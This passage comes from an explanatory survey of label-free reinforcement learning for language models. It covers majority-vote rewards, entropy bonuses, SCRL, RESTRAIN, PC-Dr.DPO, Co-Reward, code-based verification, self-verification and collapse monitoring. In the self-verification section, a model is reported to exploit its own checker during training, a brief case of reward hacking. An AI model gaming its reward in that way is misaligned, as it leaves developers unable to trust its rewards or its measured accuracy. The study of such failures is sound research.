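- If the answer is correct, the reward becomes r − γ_p · log π(y).
- If it is wrong, the reward becomes r + γ_n · log π(y).

Here γ_p and γ_n are adjustable strengths, unrelated to the guidance weight. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the first formula adds a bonus that is largest for unlikely correct solutions, and the second subtracts a penalty that is largest for unlikely wrong ones. The bonus raises entropy among correct solutions, and the penalty lowers it among wrong ones. The model's most likely wrong answer gets the smallest penalty, but every wrong answer still receives a lower reward than every correct one.

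In one comparison with the untrained model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved in one attempt by 9.5 percentage points but lowered the share solved at least once in 8,192 attempts by 3.8 points. Differential smoothing raised the one-attempt share by 12.7 points and the 8,192-attempt share by 1.6. On math tests, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 0.2 to 2.9 points with one attempt and by 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64 attempts.

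Gai and colleagues also tested applying the bonus for higher entropy to all rollouts alike. The table shows its effect on the share of problems solved within eight attempts and the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
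| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Spreading probability more widely helps a model find an answer when a problem has many solutions. When there are few, it mostly adds wrong answers, and a penalty on entropy can work better. The penalty improved on ordinary reinforcement learning on MATH500 but did worse on Countdown. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but they help explain why studies have reached opposite conclusions about entropy. Differential smoothing outperformed both the entropy bonus and the penalty, but it needs to know which rollouts are correct. RENT and one-shot minimization use no labels, so they reward confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

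## Safeguards for training without labels

A model trained on its own votes can collapse, or it can lock in wrong answers to individual questions while its average scores rise. Researchers have proposed many safeguards that need no labelled answers. Some treat the model's votes more cautiously, some collect votes on a rephrased question or from other models, and some run a check outside the model. A safeguard can correct a systematic error only if it adds information that isn't affected by the same error, so treating the votes more cautiously, on its own, helps mainly when the vote is close.

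### Rewarding only clear majorities

A weakly supported answer can have an outsized effect on training. GRPO, the usual algorithm, subtracts the average reward for a question from each rollout's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share f of the rollouts earns 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded rollout gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f). That weight is 0.33 when nine tenths of the rollouts agree on the rewarded answer and 3, nine times as large, when only one tenth do.

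*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SCRL, which rewards the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5 percent of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise no answer gets a positive label. SCRL also gives negative labels to answers that have less than 12.5 percent of the votes and come from rollouts with at least average entropy for that question. A small extra term favours low-entropy rollouts.

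In the earlier example, the model gave a wrong answer with a probability of 40 percent and the right one with 35 percent, and the remaining 25 percent was spread across other answers. With 64 rollouts, SCRL would withhold the positive label about three quarters of the time, whereas plain majority voting would usually reward the wrong answer.

With 32 votes per question, SCRL averaged 34.7 percent over five tests for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 33.1 for plain voting, and 49.3 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 41.6. Most of the Math-7B gain came from Minerva, a set of science problems on which SCRL reached 41.6 percent, while plain voting peaked at 14.5 before training broke down. The average gain on the other four tests was 2.8 points.

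SCRL's advantage on the hardest test, AIME 2025, depends on its exact settings. With 64 votes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 22.8 percent with SCRL and 19.0 with plain voting, a difference of about one problem out of 30. The SCRL score fell to 19.0 when Yan and colleagues removed or doubled the entropy term, and to between 18.8 and 19.0 when they loosened either requirement for a positive label.

The negative labels seem to matter more. Without them, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 41.5 to 37.7 percent on AMC problems. These labels were almost always accurate on AMC, but that is easy to achieve because each question has one right answer and nearly all rare answers are wrong. When the right answer is rare, the entropy condition has to keep it from being labeled negative. Correct rollouts on AMC did have lower entropy on average, 0.225 compared with 0.279 for wrong ones. But these averages pool all the questions,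 and easy questions may have both lower entropy and more correct rollouts. The condition works only if the difference also holds among rollouts for the same question.

Caution about labels can also lower scores. On Minerva, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 2 to 4 points lower with SCRL than with plain voting. Yan and colleagues suggest that SCRL withheld the positive label too often because the model knew too little physics to agree on answers, and because differences in rounding and notation split the votes for correct ones.

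### Spreading the reward over several answers

A method can treat every answer the model gives as a possible label, instead of choosing one label or none. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) calculates a separate update for each answer, as if that answer were correct, and adds the updates together with larger weights for more common answers.

With only two answers, the two updates are exact opposites, so their sum is the ordinary majority-vote update multiplied by the difference between their weights. If the weights equalled the vote shares, a vote of five for Friday and three for Monday would push the model toward Friday at a quarter of the usual strength, and a vote of 15 to 1 would push it at 88 percent of the usual strength. Soft weights therefore slow the growth of a narrow lead but have little effect on a wide one. This also holds for RESTRAIN, which uses a bell-shaped function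 of the vote share instead.

RESTRAIN has two other parts. The first penalizes rollouts when the model is least confident, although Yu and colleagues describe it as penalizing overconfident rollouts. If the most common answer has fewer than three of 16 votes, every rollout for that question gets a negative weight. The second scales each question's updates by how strongly the original model's answers agreed, so a question that the model consistently gets wrong has more influence than one on which its answers vary.

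The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. The second column is the average across four mathematics tests, and the other two are scores on multiple-choice science tests.

| Training | Mathematics | MMLU-STEM | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Plain majority voting | 40.0 | 59.4 | 33.6 |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1 | 80.9 | 40.2 |
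| RESTRAIN without question weights | 46.3 | 63.8 | 37.0 |
| Correct answers | 49.0 | 73.7 | 38.7 |

Over all six tests, RESTRAIN averaged 51.0 percent, almost matching the 51.4 for training with correct answers. It was 2.9 points behind in mathematics, the subject it trained on, but ahead in science. The question weights added 17 points on MMLU-STEM and nothing in mathematics. MMLU-STEM is multiple-choice and the model trained only on mathematics, so such a large gain may partly reflect a change in how the model presents its answers. With a second model, OctoThinker-8B, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8 percent, about midway between 30.6 for plain voting and 39.6 for training with correct answers.

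RESTRAIN also prevented the collapse that occurred with plain voting after about 50 updates. Without the soft weights, training collapsed again, and the average ended slightly below the untrained model's. The penalty needed careful tuning, since raising its threshold from three votes to five or eight sharply reduced accuracy. Developers can find a setting that works only by testing on questions with known answers.

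Shafayat and colleagues proposed a simpler safeguard, taking all the votes once, before training. The labels then stay different for different questions, so the model can't earn full rewards by giving the same answer to everything. In tests by Yu and colleagues, this method averaged 43.1 percent, only 0.9 points more than fresh votes. The method also keeps every wrong first vote throughout training.

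### Smaller updates for unstable votes

Wang and colleagues distinguished systematic errors in the votes from errors due to small samples, and designed a method, PC-Dr.DPO, for the second kind only. It builds on *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of responses by making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In PC-Dr.DPO, the preferred response ends in the answer that won the vote and the other does not.

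The method gives each pair a score ν between 0 and 1, which rises as the model shifts toward the preferred response during the current round of training. It then weights the pairs for a question in proportion to ν^(1/β), where β is proportional to the winning answer's share of the votes. When the majority is weak, β is small and the weight concentrates on pairs with high scores. Those pairs produce small updates because each pair's contribution is also multiplied by 1 − ν.

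Suppose two pairs have scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With β = 1, their weights are 0.67 and 0.33, and the weighted average of 1 − ν is 0.33. With β = 0.25, the weights are 0.94 and 0.06, and the average falls to 0.22, so the update is about a third smaller. But at the start of each round, the model hasn't changed yet and every pair has a score of one half. The weights are equal whatever β is, so the vote share affects only later steps in the round.

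Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. Those 24 include four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed, leaving 18 clear wins. The largest wins were on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, where Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 45.3 percent, compared with 10.9 percent for plain voting.

PC-Dr.DPO also has a memory, meant to stop a model from forgetting answers it has settled on. The first time all the rollouts for a question agree, the method stores them. If a different answer wins a later vote, the method discards the new pairs and trains the model on the stored rollouts. Removing this memory lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4 to 56.3 percent, so it helps on average. But training on other questions sometimes corrects a wrong majority, and if the stored answer is wrong, the method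 undoes the correction by training the model back toward that answer.

### Why a confident mistake passes

These methods use the size of a majority as a sign of reliability, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong but decisive majority can look highly reliable. The table shows how each method would treat three questions that the model gets wrong.

| Method | 40% wrong answer, 35% right | 90% wrong answer, 5% right | All rollouts give the wrong answer |
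|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | Usually rewards the wrong answer | Rewards the wrong answer | No update |
| SCRL | Usually withholds the positive label | Rewards the wrong answer and may penalize the right one | No update |
| RESTRAIN | Pushes weakly toward the wrong answer | Pushes strongly toward it | No update |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Makes smaller updates | Makes nearly full updates | Stores the wrong answer |

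In the middle case, SCRL gives the wrong answer a reward of 0.90, apart from the entropy term. The right answer has too few votes to avoid a negative label, so its rollouts get −0.075 if they also have above-average entropy. In that case, the rule for removing implausible answers suppresses the only correct rollouts.

A stricter threshold would not fix this. Requiring a 95 percent majority would leave this mistake unrewarded, but it would also leave most correct answers to moderately difficult questions unrewarded, and it would still reward a mistake with a 96 percent majority.

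### Rephrased questions and other models

A second vote helps if it goes wrong on different questions from the first. One way to get a second vote is to reword the question. In Co-Reward, as He and colleagues summarize it, the model answers both the original question and a paraphrase, and a response earns one point for each majority answer it matches. If the two majorities disagree, each answer earns one point, so the method rewards both without deciding between them.

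Rewording a question can expose mistakes that depend on a particular phrase, but not a misconception about the subject. It can also hide an ambiguity. If the model rewords a request as "Shift Wednesday's meeting forward by two days", it is still unclear whether the user means Monday or Friday. If the model instead writes "Postpone Wednesday's meeting by two days", it builds its own misreading into the new question, and almost every answer in the second vote will be Friday.

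In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Co-Reward beat plain voting in only two of the 30 combinations. In one of those, plain voting had collapsed, and Co-Reward still finished below the untrained model. So for these models and tests, the second view seems to have added little independent information.

Using different models should make the votes more independent, though the models often learn from similar text. RLCCF pools the votes of several models and weights each model's votes in proportion to the size of its largest group of matching answers, so a consistent mistake can outweigh a correct answer with more votes. Suppose three models answer a question 16 times each. One gives the same wrong answer 15 times, and the others give the right answer 8 and 9 times, with their remaining answers scattered. The right answer leads by 17 votes to 15, but after weighting, the wrong answer has 15 ×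 15 = 225 points and the right one has 8 × 8 + 9 × 9 = 145.

Developers can measure how independent two votes' errors are on a small set of questions with known answers. If each vote is wrong on 30 percent of questions and the errors are independent, both should be wrong on 9 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on about 22 percent, and the second vote offers much less protection than it would if the errors were independent. The votes reinforce an error only when they choose the same wrong answer, so those cases are worth counting separately.

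### Checking the votes with code

Calculation can check an answer without relying on agreement. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method in which a second language model reads the question and each rollout, then writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one. Training then proceeds as in ordinary majority voting.

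Suppose 40 rollouts agree on a wrong answer and 12 give the right one, and a rollout that passes the check counts as five votes instead of one. If eight of the 12 pass and none of the 40 do, the right answer wins 44 to 40. But if the check also mistakenly passes two of the 40, the wrong answer wins 48 to 44.

Verification raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests by 1.5 to 2.9 points for five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scores rose from 15.8 to 20.8 percent on AIME 2024, from 48.9 to 50.9 on AMC and from 73.0 to 74.6 on MATH-500. The AIME gain is the largest but amounts to one or two problems.

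Liao and colleagues found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. Assuming most rollouts for each question had converged after plain voting, the scores at that point suggest that the majority was wrong on roughly 84 percent of AIME questions, 51 percent of AMC questions and 27 percent of MATH-500 questions.

Yet verification changed the winning answer least often on the hardest test, on 5.4 percent of AIME questions compared with 10.8 percent on AMC and 12.9 percent on MATH-500. Most wrong majorities on AIME therefore seem to have survived. A changed label is also not necessarily a corrected one. Verification changed the answer on about 64 MATH-500 questions, but the gain in accuracy was equivalent to eight questions. Some changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another or overturned a correct vote, and others may have fixed labels that plain voting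 would have corrected later. Counting the correct labels before and after verification would show how much each explanation contributes.

About half of the AIME gain didn't require running code. When a checking model of the same size judged the rollouts without running a program, accuracy reached 18.3 percent. Running the code raised it to 20.8 percent, and using a checker with 7 billion parameters raised it to 21.7 percent. Giving verified rollouts five votes each worked better than giving them ten or counting only verified rollouts, presumably because the checker also makes mistakes.

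A checker with half a billion parameters lowered the average to 14.3 percent, from 15.7 percent with plain voting. It often wrote programs that didn't run or that only printed the rollout's answer. If it copied every answer, all the rollouts would pass and the result would be the same as with plain voting.

The checks also miss errors of interpretation. If the model misreads a request to move Wednesday's meeting forward two days, a program that adds two days to Wednesday will correctly print Friday, and a checker that shares the misreading will give the wrong answer extra votes. And if every rollout is wrong, the method can't choose the right answer even when the program computes it, because it uses the program's output only to accept or reject answers the model has already given.

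Verification can save computation despite the extra step. On AIME, 16 rollouts with verification did better than 64 without it. At the maximum lengths allowed, the verified setup uses about 57,000 tokens per question instead of 164,000. Liao and colleagues also applied the approach to logic puzzles, with a theorem prover in place of Python.

### The model as its own checker

He and colleagues tested whether a model can do the checking itself. They used Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, with 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 13, one solution is 7 × 3 − 8. Such an expression takes some search to find but only a line of arithmetic to check.

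In one experiment, Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 4,000 puzzles and tested on another 1,000. One copy of each model was rewarded according to its own verdict on whether its solution was correct. A second copy was rewarded for confidence, measured by sequence log-probability, and a third for solutions that were actually correct. The self-verification reward led to much higher accuracy than the confidence reward for both models.

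The description of the rewards is ambiguous. In one sentence, He and colleagues write that they computed rewards with a program that checks whether an expression reaches the target. Elsewhere they say the reward used in training was the model's verdict. The results fit only the second account. Reward accuracy dropped at around update 200 and then recovered to somewhat above 0.5. They explain the drop as the model exploiting its checker, but if the program had supplied the rewards, they would all have been correct and the model would have had nothing to exploit. The program presumably supplied the rewards for the third copy and measured the accuracy of the other copies' rewards.

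The model itself produced the successful reward, without an outside check, and the reward was far from reliable. If reward accuracy here means the share of correct verdicts, random verdicts would score 0.5. The share of correct solutions still kept rising, which suggests that a noisy check can be useful if its mistakes don't consistently favour one kind of wrong answer.

The results also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two checking prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60 percent to above 80 percent.

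He and colleagues argue that outside checks can scale further than confidence rewards because a program that evaluates arithmetic stays equally reliable as the model changes. This argument doesn't extend to a model's own verdicts, which can change with training, as the drop at update 200 shows. Countdown doesn't require those verdicts, since a few lines of code can provide perfect rewards using the target and numbers in the question, without any labelled answers. Self-verification would be more useful for tasks that no program can check, but on those tasks a model may find checking as hard as solving, and it may misread the question in the same way when solving and when checking.

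### Predicting collapse

He and colleagues also propose using collapse to choose a model. Developers who plan reinforcement learning with correct answers often have several possible starting models, and trying each one is expensive. They would instead train each model on its own majority votes and record the *Model Collapse Step*, the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. A model whose favoured answers are more often right should take longer to collapse, and should also benefit more from training with correct answers.

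They tried this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. For comparison, they also trained each model on the 17,000 DAPO problems using the correct answers, and measured its gain on AIME 2024. Models that took longer to collapse gained more. The collapse step predicted the gain at least as well as a common alternative, which compares a model's success in 256 attempts with its success in one.

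With settings chosen to speed up collapse, three of the seven models lasted 14, 19 and 22 updates, and the other four lasted 112, 128, 172 and 195. A strong correlation could therefore come mostly from the gap between weak and strong models, and it is less useful for choosing between two strong ones.

The test used 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for ordinary training, a 5.6-fold saving. Both estimates assume the same number of tokens per update, so the saving comes entirely from stopping sooner, after an average of 95 updates instead of about 531. The saving is therefore smallest for the models that last longest, which are the ones a developer most wants to find. It was 38-fold for the model that lasted 14 updates and 2.7-fold for the one that lasted 195. For a model that doesn't collapse, like the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the test gives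 only a lower limit on the collapse step.

He and colleagues list the test as requiring no correct answers. This is true of the training, which uses only votes, but calculating reward accuracy requires the correct answers to at least some of the questions. They had those answers because DAPO includes them. A developer with a new, unlabelled collection would need to either label a sample or find a substitute signal and show that it ranks models in the same way.

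### Stopping in time

Stopping at the 1 percent threshold is also far too late, because almost every reward is wrong by then. Developers can watch for earlier warning signs that need no labels, such as the same answer winning on many unrelated questions, a sudden jump in agreement, or answers that become very short or repetitive.

These signs reveal a general breakdown, but not a model that has settled on wrong answers to particular questions. In that case, agreement rises smoothly, the answers differ from question to question, and the text looks normal, just as in successful training.

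Developers need a labelled sample to tell whether training is correcting errors or locking them in. They can use the sample to monitor training without using it for rewards. It should include some of the training questions, because a separate test set would not have revealed the problem in the wrong-vote experiment.

The size of the sample limits how small a change in accuracy it can detect. When a model gets about half the questions right, the 95 percent margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 questions and 5 with 400. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after an update narrows this margin and shows which answers changed from right to wrong. A developer can then return to an earlier version of the model and leave the affected questions out of further training.

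When researchers compare methods, they already use known answers to choose better stopping points. For example, Yan and colleagues normally trained for 10 passes through MATH-500, but plain voting collapsed in one of their settings, so they cut that training to four passes to make the comparison fair.
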